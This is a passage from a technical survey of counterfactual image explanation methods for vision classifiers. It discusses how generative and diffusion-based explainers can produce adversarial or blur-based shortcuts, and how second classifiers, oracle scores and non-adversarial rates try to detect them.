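It can also favour global changes. Take a grey picture of 128 by 128 pixels and a code with two numbers, one that brightens every pixel by one level and one that brightens only the 400 pixels of the teeth. Suppose one level of brightness raises the smile score by 0.01 at a tooth pixel and by 0.001 anywhere else. The first number then raises the score by about 20 and the second by 4, so the shift moves the overall brightness five times as far, although the classifier is ten times as sensitive to each tooth pixel. (The numbers are invented, and an autoencoder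 might scale its code differently.)

When the autoencoder's code was large, Cohen and colleagues saw spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease. With a smaller code, the heart changed size as it should, but a code that was too small lost details such as the ribs. They settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. Larger codes overlapped better with doctors' outlines of the disease, even though the explanations looked worse. To avoid counting blur from the autoencoder itself, they compare each shifted image with the unshifted reconstruction rather than the original X-ray.

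Two radiologists then rated 240 predictions, half of them false alarms, once with conventional heatmaps and once with the new method. Their confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). For false alarms, where it should have fallen, it rose by 0.04, which is not significant. So realistic animations did not help the radiologists notice when the classifier was wrong.

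*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, by Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), follows the same kind of gradient with an invertible model, which turns an image into a code of the same size and back without loss, so poor reconstruction doesn't cause blur. An invertible model can produce any image, including noise, so JJᵀ no longer removes any direction completely. It enlarges changes in the directions along which real images vary and shrinks the rest. Sharpness and lighting vary between real photographs, so changes to them should be preserved.

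Goldwasser and Hooker repeat the step until the classifier's output reaches a target, such as 0.75 for a face that started below 0.5. They use StyleGAN3 for CelebA and add no penalty on the size of the change, partly because a penalty that favours changing few pixels would rule out simple global changes such as lighting. Only the GAN's realism and the starting point then limit global changes.

Goldwasser and Hooker also measure what changed between a photograph and its counterfactual. They train simple models on the codes of 10,000 faces to predict attributes such as lipstick or wavy hair, and each attribute's score is the difference in its prediction between the two images. They left out "blurry", along with expressions and some more abstract labels, to concentrate on concrete facial features. If their counterfactuals were softer than the originals, the scores would not show it. They show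 a similar gap in one counterfactual for a gender classifier, which cut a person's hair short although hair length wasn't among the attributes. Putting "blurry" back would take one more simple model and would give an auditor a measure of softness for every counterfactual.

The experiment with handwritten digits used a small autoencoder trained with a penalty on strong edges to keep the strokes smooth. That penalty may suit digits, but it also biases every counterfactual towards soft edges.

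Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, replace the search with a trained network, C3LT. It learns to turn any image's latent code into the code of its counterfactual, so it is an explanation generator that works inside another generator. They write that successful counterfactuals usually avoid being adversarial by staying on the data manifold. They acknowledge that working with latent codes doesn't guarantee this, and add a discriminator.

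### Diffusion models

DiME starts from a noisy version of the photograph and removes the noise in steps. At each step it nudges the image towards the target class and limits the distance from the original. The changes can affect the whole picture, including the background. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, found that DiME's default settings changed the classifier's decision for only 41 per cent of larger CelebA images, and that a stronger nudge raised this to 97 per cent.

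Their own method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but passes the image through a diffusion model before the classifier sees it:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{class}}\bigl(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

Here y' is the target class, and F_τ is a filter that adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it. The noise destroys fine adversarial patterns, so the attack has to make changes that survive the filter. ACE then keeps only the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the photograph.

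Jeanneret and colleagues designed the filter to remove high frequencies, which blocks attacks that add fine noise. It doesn't prevent blurring, because a blur also removes high frequencies. A tint or a change of brightness should pass through as well. The second stage hinders global changes more because it discards small differences. It would probably turn a whole-image blur into a blur around the eyes, hair and mouth, where blurring changes the pixels most.

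The filter also misses some hidden changes. ACE uses a shortened version of it during the search to save time. When Jeanneret and colleagues passed the results through the full version, the flip rate fell by about 6 percentage points, from 99.8 to 93.4 per cent for smiles and from 99.6 to 93.5 per cent for age.

Their results also cast doubt on a common measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance. The smile counterfactuals scored 1.87 before filtering, although some contained visible artefacts, and a worse 2.64 after full filtering. Most pixels in a counterfactual come straight from its original, so comparing counterfactuals with their originals gives too good a score. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore compare counterfactuals with a separate set of real photographs. The two versions then scored about the same for smiles (4.63 and 4.61), and the filtered version scored better for age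 (6.20 against 6.71).

### Guidance from a robust classifier

Attacks on adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to resist small perturbations, tend to produce visible and meaningful changes instead of noise. Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations, or DVCE (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), uses this property to explain ordinary classifiers. At each diffusion step, it computes the gradients of the explained classifier and a separate robust classifier. If the angle between them is too large, it replaces the robust classifier's gradient with the nearest direction inside a cone around the explained classifier's gradient. The corrected direction therefore always points towards higher confidence in the target class under the explained classifier.

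The objection that the picture may then describe the robust classifier has limited force. Suppose the cone allows 30 degrees and the two gradients are at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions nearly are. The corrected direction then has cos² 30°, or 75 per cent, of its squared length along the gradient of the classifier being explained and 25 per cent along the robust classifier's. The robust classifier may still have a disproportionate influence on the finished picture, because an ordinary classifier's gradient contains much fine noise, which the diffusion model tends to remove.

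This guidance probably discourages blurring only a little. Yin and colleagues found that blur harms an adversarially trained network much less than an ordinary one, so the robust classifier does little to steer the search toward blur. But the cone keeps every step close to the explained classifier's gradient, so the search can still blur the image if that classifier responds strongly to blur. The cone also makes DVCE less likely to hide a real reliance on sharpness.

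ACE does not use the second classifier, but a similar objection applies. During the search, the classifier receives only filtered images, so the search tests the classifier and the filter together. If the classifier relies on fine detail that the filter removes, the search may change the decision in another way.

### Working in the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues' complaint that external encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own features leads them to a different design. In their method, Mirror-CFE, the classifier itself is the encoder. The last layer of most classifiers draws a flat boundary between two classes, w·z + b = 0, in the space of the features z that the earlier layers compute. Chowdhury and colleagues treat this boundary as a mirror and move the features straight towards their reflection:

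$$z_k = z - 2k\, \frac{w \cdot z + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

At k = 0.5 the features z_k reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the reflection, where the two classes' scores are swapped. A trained generator turns each z_k into an image, and the classifier should compute z_k again from that image.

This ties the explanation to the classifier more closely than a search in another model's code, but it still needs a generator. Many different images can produce the same features. If blurring a grin and closing the mouth have the same effect on z, the classifier's features don't favor either image. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that images rebuilt from the features alone looked blurry or artificial at higher resolutions, and inferred that the features lack fine detail. They solved the problem by passing information from earlier layers directly to the generator. The classifier may still use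 fine detail to compute its features and then discard it.

The development of Mirror-CFE provides some of the clearest evidence that requiring realistic images doesn't always prevent shortcuts. When Chowdhury and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on pixel distance, their generator learned to change an image's class with invisible noise. Their loss includes a GAN term, which evidently wasn't enough to stop this. Zhao had reported that his generator did not produce adversarial examples and credited the discriminator, so the protection seems to depend on the details of the system. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that makes distances between images roughly proportional to distances between features. They also limited changes to regions that matter for either class. When they removed that limit, the changes became global, so the discriminator was not what had kept them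 local.

The test for adversarial changes was to blur each counterfactual and check whether it was still in the target class. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals in that class before and after the blur.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, an adversarial attack | 100 → 74 | 100 → 88 | 99 → 99 |
| ExpGAN, a trained generator | 100 → 61 | 99 → 82 | 60 → 50 |
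| C3LT | 100 → 79 | 100 → 87 | 99 → 99 |
| REVISE, a search for each image | 2 → 15 | 19 → 8 | 11 → 37 |
| CEM, a search for each image | 3 → 16 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 44 |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 100 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |

C3LT uses a generative model and a discriminator to keep its images realistic, yet about a fifth of its digits were no longer classified as the target class after blurring. This suggests that the classifier had assigned those digits to the target class because of fine, fragile detail.

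The test is less reliable than it appears from the bottom row. On blood cells, the adversarial attack passed as easily as Mirror-CFE. Chowdhury and colleagues describe Mirror-CFE's first image past the boundary as adversarial for the blood cells and most of the clothing they show, yet 99 per cent of these images pass the test. For REVISE and CEM, the blur moved many blood cells into the target class. The test also can't detect a generator that flips the class by blurring, since an image that blurring has moved into the target class will usually stay there when blurred further.

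### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

A perfect generative model would exclude adversarial examples that lie off the data manifold, but a classifier can also misclassify a plausible image. In an on-manifold adversarial example, a small change makes the classifier err while the image stays realistic and keeps its true label.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) showed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that such examples exist. One of their datasets consists of letters that a program draws from known fonts and then shifts, rotates or distorts, so the manifold is known exactly. They searched over the program's settings and found letters that a classifier misread, even though every one was a legitimate member of the dataset. They argue that these are generalisation errors of the same kind as mistakes on an ordinary test set.

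Photographs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a generative model. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues tested this by photographing a person with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier labelled the photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. They also photographed someone before and after frowning, and an age classifier's output changed from "young" to "old". These are single demonstrations, not measured rates, but the photographs were unaltered, so their realism isn't in doubt.

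The cheekbones are also a good explanation because they led to a correct prediction about a new photograph. So an on-manifold adversarial example can reveal a spurious cue, but a blurred snapshot is just as realistic and may reveal very little.

### When realism hides a true cue

A stronger preference for realistic images can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a smile classifier relies mainly on a watermark that appears in one photograph in a thousand, and to a lesser extent on the mouth. Adding the watermark raises the probability of the target class to 0.95, and changing the mouth raises it to 0.60. Suppose also that half of all photographs have a mouth of the new shape, that the realism term is the negative logarithm of how common the feature is, and that its weight is b. Leaving out the distance term, the total losses are

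$$\text{watermark: } 0.05 + 6.9\,b, \qquad \text{mouth: } 0.51 + 0.69\,b$$

The watermark has the lower loss when b is below about 0.07, so the user learns what the classifier mostly relies on, but at larger values of b the mouth has the lower loss. Both images flip the class, so the user can't tell from the flip rate that the explanation has changed.

A generative model may also be unable to draw the cue. StylEx's result on the retina is the extreme case, since a GAN trained without the classifier produced no flips at all. Here the failure is at least obvious. It is more dangerous when the model can't draw the main cue but can draw a minor one, because the method then succeeds and shows the minor one. In Müller and Berens's experiment, for example, the classifier relied partly on a missing band of frequencies. A generative model trained only on unfiltered scans would probably redraw the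 deposits under the retina and never remove the band. (The classifier-free CycleGAN of Narayanaswamy and colleagues did find signs of the same retinal disease that StylEx's baseline missed, but it had learned from separate collections of healthy and diseased eyes.)

Some newer methods deliberately restrict how the image can change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses a causal model to avoid changing spurious factors. This suits a user who wants to know what would really have to be different in the scene, but not an auditor looking for spurious cues, because the classifier may rely on the factors the method avoids changing.

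*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) treats realism, the size of the change and the effect on the classifier as separate objectives for GAN-generated images. It optimises them together without fixing their weights in advance, which gives a range of compromises. An auditor can do something similar by training an explanation generator with several weights on the realism term and comparing the images. If the mouth changes at a high weight and a watermark appears at a low one, the classifier may well respond to both. If a low weight brings only blur or noise, the auditor can't tell from this comparison whether it is a true cue or a shortcut.

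## Tests on a second classifier

When an image change flips the explained classifier's prediction but no other classifier's, the flip probably depends on that one network's weights. For example, most of Baluja and Fischer's attack images failed against classifiers that were not used to train the generator. Many evaluations therefore show each counterfactual image to a second classifier and count how many also flip its prediction. This test catches invisible signals fairly well, but blurred images can still pass because most ordinary classifiers respond to blur.

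### Fresh and distilled classifiers

A researcher can train the second classifier afresh on labelled photographs or distil it, which means training it to reproduce the outputs of the classifier being explained.

A newly trained classifier learns to use whatever image features help it predict the labels. If a counterfactual changes this classifier's prediction too, the image contains something that training on such labels tends to make classifiers respond to. If the prediction stays the same, either the counterfactual exploited the explained classifier's particular weights, or the explained classifier learned something that the new one didn't.

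A distilled classifier should reproduce the explained classifier's behaviour, including its flaws. If a counterfactual image flips the explained classifier's prediction but not the distilled one's, that is therefore stronger evidence that the image contains a signal specific to the explained classifier's weights. However, the distilled classifier is a reliable copy only for the kinds of image used to distil it.

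Suppose a smile classifier has learned to use a watermark, and a counterfactual flips its prediction by adding one. A new classifier trained on the same photographs will probably have learned the watermark too, so the counterfactual will also flip its prediction. A new classifier trained on photographs without watermarks will ignore the watermark, and its prediction won't flip, even though the counterfactual is faithful to the original classifier. A distilled classifier will respond to the watermark if the distillation images included watermarks.

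Rodríguez and colleagues also used a second network in their test for non-trivial counterfactuals, but they counted a counterfactual as a success if it flipped the first classifier's prediction and not the second's. Most evaluations that use a second classifier would count that result as a failure.

The second classifier also has to agree with the explained one about the original photograph. If it already classifies 8 of 100 smiling faces as "not smiling", those 8 will pass the test without any change to the image, so it is safer to leave them out.

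### Measures that tiny changes satisfy

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, examined whether the usual measures distinguish good counterfactuals from tiny adversarial changes. On CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of the CelebA faces, they added or removed makeup with three methods. Wachter's method searches the pixels directly. A prototype-guided search also uses an autoencoder to move the image towards typical members of the target class. The third method uses an invertible network that classifies the faces and generates counterfactuals.

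| Measure | Wachter's search | Prototype-guided search | Invertible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, per cent | 96.1 | 81.1 | 99.3 |
| Size of the pixel change (lower is better) | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score, per cent | 82.8 | 32.8 | 89.9 |

The invertible network's images looked the most realistic to people but rank last on the size of the change. IM1 compares how well two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class, can rebuild the image. Its scores hardly differ between the three methods. The Fréchet distance ranks the invertible network first here, but on handwritten digits it gave Wachter's search a better score, even though that method's images looked worse.

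Another measure, IM2, compares two reconstructions of an image, one from an autoencoder trained on the target class and one from an autoencoder trained on all classes. A nearly black picture scored better on IM2 than a clear digit 8, and Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that the measure can favor methods that remove information. Blurring also removes information, so it might improve IM2 scores, but they didn't test blurred images.

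The oracle score is their simpler remedy. They train a fresh classifier o, the "oracle", and calculate

$$\text{oracle score} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(c) = o(c)\bigr]$$

where C is the set of counterfactuals that flipped the explained classifier f, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two classifiers agree and 0 otherwise. It exposes the prototype-guided search, since two thirds of that method's flips failed on the oracle. But it gives 82.8 per cent to Wachter's search, whose changes were small and unrealistic. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may fool the oracle as well. For the two search methods, the oracle had the same architecture as the explained classifier and differed only in its starting weights and training run, which may have made this more likely.

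The score can also depend heavily on the oracle. On handwritten digits, rescaling the pixel values from a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1, and retraining the oracle to match, lowered the score for Wachter's search from 73.4 to 48.3 per cent, even though the counterfactuals were the same. The other two methods' scores moved by about one point. The ranking of the methods did not change, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

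Their other proposal, the Label Variation Score, uses a separate classifier for each of several attributes:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\bigl(o_l(x),\, o_l(x')\bigr)$$

Here o_l gives the probabilities for attribute l, and d_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they differ between the original and the counterfactual. A good makeup counterfactual should change the probabilities for lipstick but not those for smiling. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the score on images of digits with random labels, where a few coloured pixels in the top left corner gave the label. The score correctly showed that both search methods had altered the irrelevant digits and that the invertible network had not.

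This score could help detect blur because CelebA's attributes include "blurry". A high score for "blurry" and low scores for all other attributes except the target would suggest a blurred image. But the classifiers for the other attributes may also respond to blur, so the pattern might be less clear.

### The non-adversarial rate

Bender and colleagues distil their second classifier. They start from criteria that Swartout and Moore wrote in 1993 for explanations of expert systems, and adapt three of them to counterfactual images:

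- Fidelity requires a change that is plausible in practice and to which the classifier responds strongly enough to cross the decision boundary robustly.
- Understandability requires that only a few meaningful features change.
- Sufficiency requires several different counterfactuals for each image, since a decision may depend on several features.

They argue that the realism requirement in methods such as DiME and ACE ensures only plausibility, which is half of fidelity. A classifier can have small irregularities even on realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them.

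The non-adversarial rate measures the other half. Bender and colleagues distil a new model from the explained classifier, with different starting weights, and calculate

$$\text{non-adversarial rate} = \frac{\text{images that flip both classifiers}}{\text{images that flip the explained classifier}}$$

The understandability measure is how far the change concentrates on one attribute, and the sufficiency measure is how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ. For ordinary faces, both use the outputs of a network that recognises CelebA's 40 attributes. If a blur moved the "blurry" output far more than the rest, it would score well on understandability.

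The tests cover six combinations of data and classifier. Four use CelebA faces. One of these classifiers detects smiles, one detects blond hair, and two detect smiles in images where a copyright tag in the corner tends to accompany a smile. The fifth combination uses artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class, but the classifier mostly uses the brightness of the background. The sixth uses Camelyon17 tissue slides, with the hospital as the spurious cue. All the classifiers are ResNet-18 networks except for one vision transformer.

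### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues' own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer or SCE, runs a separate search for each image. Before the search, they distil the explained classifier f into a smoother model f̂. They train f̂ to match f on images altered by an adversarial attack and on blends of two images, and they give it activation functions that reduce abrupt changes in its gradient. Each step of the search is then

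$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma\, \nabla \bigl(\hat{f} \circ D\bigr)(z + \varepsilon)$$

where z is the current image, ε is added noise, D is the diffusion model that removes it, and γ sets the size of the step. After every step, SCE restores the original pixels in parts of the image to keep the change compact, and blocks directions that an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph has used. The search stops when f itself changes its answer.

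The table gives each method's flip rate, with the non-adversarial rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, ResNet-18 | 99.0 (98.0) | 100.0 (91.0) | 100.0 (78.0) | 81.0 (92.6) |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0 (80.4) | 92.0 (64.1) | 75.0 (52.3) | 91.0 (97.8) |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 (55.9) | 88.5 (12.4) | 57.5 (14.8) | 94.0 (100.0) |
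| Smiles with tag, transformer | 59.0 (54.6) | 90.0 (15.6) | 75.0 (10.7) | 66.5 (63.9) |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4 (100.0) | 31.9 (28.4) | 24.0 (36.7) | 100.0 (96.1) |
| Tissue, ResNet-18 | 56.5 (29.2) | 93.0 (44.6) | 77.5 (60.0) | 53.0 (100.0) |

On the tagged faces, DiME flipped the ResNet-18's prediction for 88.5 per cent of the images, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips held on the distilled model. Judged by flip rate alone, DiME would seem to explain this classifier well.

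The non-adversarial rate can mislead in the opposite direction because it ignores failed attempts. ACE's rate of 100 per cent on the squares covers only the 3.4 per cent of images that it flipped. Multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the share of images flipped gives the share of attempted images that flip both classifiers. On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, this share is 94 per cent for SCE, 19 for ACE and 11 for DiME. For ordinary smiles, however, SCE comes last with 75 per cent, compared with 97 for ACE, because it often failed to flip the explained classifier.

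There is some evidence that the non-adversarial rate measures something useful. Bender and colleagues also repaired the classifiers with each method's counterfactuals and recorded the gain, the share of errors that the repair removed. On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, the gain was 69.6 per cent for SCE, 37.8 for ACE, 8.3 for FastDiME and 3.0 for DiME. The methods' non-adversarial rates follow the same order.

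On the squares, removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered the flip rate from 100 to 48.5 per cent and the non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. Without the smoothed model, SCE flipped only 2 per cent of images, too few for the non-adversarial rate to mean much. The non-adversarial rate was 93.6 per cent without the mechanism that keeps changes compact, and 89.0 per cent without the one that makes counterfactuals differ from each other.

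The comparison somewhat favours SCE, which searches on one model distilled from the explained classifier and is then tested on another model distilled from the same classifier. ACE and DiME don't search on a distilled model. An experiment in *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), which describes a related method, suggests that this difference matters. For blond hair, following the gradient of a distilled classifier instead of the original raised the non-adversarial rate from 44.4 to 86.7 per cent. Smoother gradients may well produce better explanations, but part of the increase could come from the similarity between the search model and the test model. That similarity isn't enough to pass the test, since most of SCE's flips on the squares failed when it ran without the diffusion model.

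### Committees and other judges

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) use a committee of classifiers trained on ImageNet as a substitute for human judges, which they describe as cheap but imperfect. Their version of the oracle score includes images that failed to change the explained classifier's prediction. A method that returned every photograph unchanged could therefore score well, because good classifiers agree about most photographs. They also report how often the committee chooses the target class. This avoids the problem but counts images that the explained classifier doesn't assign to that class. An auditor needs to know how often the committee and the explained classifier both assign the same image to the target class.

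Using several second classifiers at least shows how much the result depends on which one is used. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), six independently trained classifiers scored every counterfactual. The weakest ranked a random X-ray with fluid around the lungs above a random one without it in 76 per cent of cases, and the best in 86 per cent. Each had its own threshold, chosen on real X-rays, because a classifier whose probabilities run low could reject a good counterfactual at the usual threshold of 0.5. All six ranked the methods in the same order, but one method's score ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 depending on the classifier.

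The result also depends on the classifier being explained. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* repeats the blond-hair test with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on faces in which hair colour matched sex 98 per cent of the time. ACE's non-adversarial rate fell from 80.4 per cent in the earlier study to 32.7 per cent, and DiME's fell from 64.1 to 19.9 per cent. SCE's rate barely changed, at 96.5 per cent.

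The judge can also be a different kind of model. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* supplements the flip rate with assessments from vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in words. If asked what differs between two portraits, such a model might answer that one is out of focus, which no smile classifier can do.

### Shared sensitivity to blur

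A small calculation shows why a second classifier stops faint noise but not blur. Suppose the scores of two classifiers are nearly linear, with gradients

$$w_1 = u + n_1, \qquad w_2 = u + n_2$$

where u has length 1 and is a direction to which both classifiers respond. The parts n₁ and n₂ depend on each network's own weights. They have length 3 and are at right angles to u and to each other. Both scores start at 1, and the class flips at 0.

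The smallest change that flips the first classifier follows w₁ and has a length of about 0.32. It lowers the second classifier's score only from 1 to 0.9, so the flip fails the test. A change along u alone needs a length of 1, about three times as long, but it flips both classifiers.

In a real network, u could just as easily be a blur as the closing of a mouth. There is good reason to expect a blur, since blurring harmed the performance of both AlexNet and ResNet-50, and EdgeFool's strengthened edges often caused both to misclassify images. Distilling the second classifier doesn't help, because a good copy of a blur-sensitive classifier will probably be sensitive to blur too.

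Adding more classifiers to the generator's training could even encourage blurring. In the same simplified setting, the smallest change that flips K classifiers at once has K/(K + 9) of its squared length along u, which is 10 per cent for one classifier and 50 per cent for nine. The generator would rely less on each network's peculiarities and more on whatever the networks have in common, whether or not that is a feature of the scene.

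*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* acknowledges that a universal adversarial pattern could pass the test if it fooled every classifier trained on the same data. The paper also includes results in which a method has a high non-adversarial rate but gives a poor explanation. The table shows three methods' results for the blond-hair classifier.

| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Gain from repair |
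|---|---|---|
| SCE | 96.5 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 95.4 | 5.0 |
| DiDAE | 82.7 | 35.5 |

The diffusion autoencoder moves every face in one direction, which changes hair colour, makeup and apparent sex together. Nearly all its flips hold on the second classifier, but its images hardly help to repair the first, though its gain varied widely (standard deviation 13.8 over four runs). DiDAE, the paper's own method, edits one feature at a time. It has the lowest non-adversarial rate of the three and the highest gain. The paper attributes SCE's high non-adversarial rate partly to the masks and textures that SCE added to faces. In the earlier study, one of SCE's edits for removing a smile outlined the face in black and left the mouth unchanged, which is close to strengthening edges.

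The paper therefore gives most weight to the gain, because a classifier should learn nothing from a meaningless edit. This should hold for blur when the test photographs are sharp, since training on blurred grins labelled "smiling" shouldn't improve accuracy on sharp faces much. But if the classifier had wrongly learned blur as a sign of "not smiling", the same training images could correct that fault, and the gain would be positive. The gain could therefore help to distinguish a shortcut taken by the explainer from a spurious cue learned by the classifier. However, this requires test photographs in which the suspected cue no longer matches the class, and an auditor who doesn't yet know the cue can't assemble them.

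### Combining the second classifier with a filter test

A second classifier is most useful together with a test of the change itself, such as running the explained classifier on only the part of the change that the fitted filter reproduces. In the worked example with three invented generators, this filter test hardly distinguished B, whose faint pattern causes the flip, from C, which closes the mouth. A second classifier should distinguish them, because most of C's flips would also occur on it and B's probably would not.

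The table gives the likely interpretation of each combination, assuming a distilled classifier that agrees with the explained one on nearly all the original photographs.

| | Counterfactual also flips the distilled classifier | Counterfactual doesn't flip the distilled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter alone flips the explained classifier** | Blur or sharpening is enough to cause the flip, and both networks probably respond to it. This could be an explainer shortcut or a true global cue. | Blur or sharpening is enough to cause the flip, but the copy is less sensitive to it. The distillation images may have been too alike in sharpness to teach the copy this response. |
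| **Filter alone doesn't flip it** | The rest of the change matters. It could be a feature of the scene, such as a closed mouth, or a pattern that fools many classifiers. | A signal specific to the explained classifier's weights is likely, and any visible blur is probably a by-product. A rare cue that the copy never learned is also possible. |

The top left cell remains the most ambiguous after testing on a second classifier. An auditor could narrow it down with two distilled copies of the explained classifier instead of one. The ordinary copy is trained on unaltered photographs, labelled with the explained classifier's answers. The blur-tolerant copy is also trained on blurred and sharpened versions of each photograph, which keep the label of the unaltered one. If a counterfactual flips the ordinary copy but not the blur-tolerant one, the flip probably depends on sharpness.

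This comparison is a suggestion, not an established test. It wouldn't require fitting a filter, so it might also detect a blur that is confined to the mouth or varies across the image. But the blur-tolerant copy would probably be less sensitive to all fine detail, and might fail to respond to a counterfactual that correctly removes the creases around the eyes. The auditor would have to check the copy on pairs of real photographs that differ in such details.
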